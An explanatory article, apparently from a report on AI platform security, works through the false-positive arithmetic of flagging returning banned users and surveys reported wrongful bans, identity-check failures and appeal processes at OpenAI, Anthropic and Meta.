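Suppose 10,000 of a service's 100 million accounts belong to returning banned users. A linking system finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other accounts. It produces 9,000 correct flags and 99,990 wrong ones, so about one flag in 12 is correct.

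Suppose human reviewers uphold 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones. Alternatively, the service could search only a million accounts it has some other reason to suspect, such as new accounts that share a payment card with a banned one. The table assumes this smaller group contains 8,000 of the 10,000 returning users.

| Approach | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct | Returning users missed |
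|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search every account | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% | 1,000 |
| Search every account, then review | 8,550 | 5,000 | 63% | 1,450 |
| Search the suspected group | 7,200 | 992 | 88% | 2,800 |
| Search the suspected group, then review | 6,840 | 50 | 99% | 3,160 |

Reviewing the results of a broad search takes a lot of time. At ten minutes a case, checking all 108,990 flags would take about 18,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people. Checking the 8,192 flags from the smaller search would take less than 1,400 hours.

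The improvement also depends on the reviewers having new evidence. If they see only the shared payment card that triggered the flag, they may mistake a married couple for one person, as the system did. The suspected group is also harder to judge because its innocent members resemble banned users more than most people do. If the system wrongly flagged 1% of them instead of 0.1%, only 42% of its flags would be correct before review.

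Looking for fewer people doesn't solve the problem by itself. OpenAI has said it will prioritize finding the most dangerous banned users. If 100 of them had returned and the system still flagged 0.1% of everyone else, it would find 90 of them and wrongly flag about 100,000 other users. A shorter list should produce fewer chance matches, but the error rate would have to fall by a large factor before a flag alone could justify a ban.

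The service could respond to a flag by asking for identification instead of closing the account. In the broad search, it would ask almost 100,000 innocent people for their documents. If one in 20 couldn't or wouldn't provide them, about 5,000 would lose access. That is far better than banning them all, but no better than the human review in the table.

### Wrongful bans and the chance to appeal

Successful appeals show that AI services ban some people by mistake, but they don't show how often this happens. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1,500 successful appeals in the second half of 2024, equal to about 0.14% of the accounts Anthropic banned in that period. In the first half of 2026, successful appeals equalled about 0.37% of bans.

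Identity checks can go wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that a technical problem in its verification process led it to remove some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue, the programme's lower tier. It apologised and told them to apply again, but didn't promise to restore their access. OpenAI's support staff also can't override a failed identity check or explain why it failed, so mistakes are hard to correct.

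A more disputed case involves Russian passport holders. A paying Claude subscriber in New Zealand reported losing access immediately after showing a Russian passport, and people with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independent evidence that nationality was the cause. Anthropic supports Claude in New Zealand, and its published rules don't list Russian citizenship as grounds for suspension. The ID checks may have led to the suspensions, or Anthropic may have requested ID because it already suspected the accounts. The users can't tell which, so they don't know what to dispute.

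Anthropic lets banned users log in to appeal and lets those banned for misuse export their data. This matters to people who have lost access to months of work.

But proof of identity helps only if someone examines it. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a community organiser whose accounts Meta deleted over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent identity documents and contacted Meta's staff, but made no progress until The New York Times intervened. Meta says its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators. Even if that's true, someone still has to correct the remaining mistakes. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.
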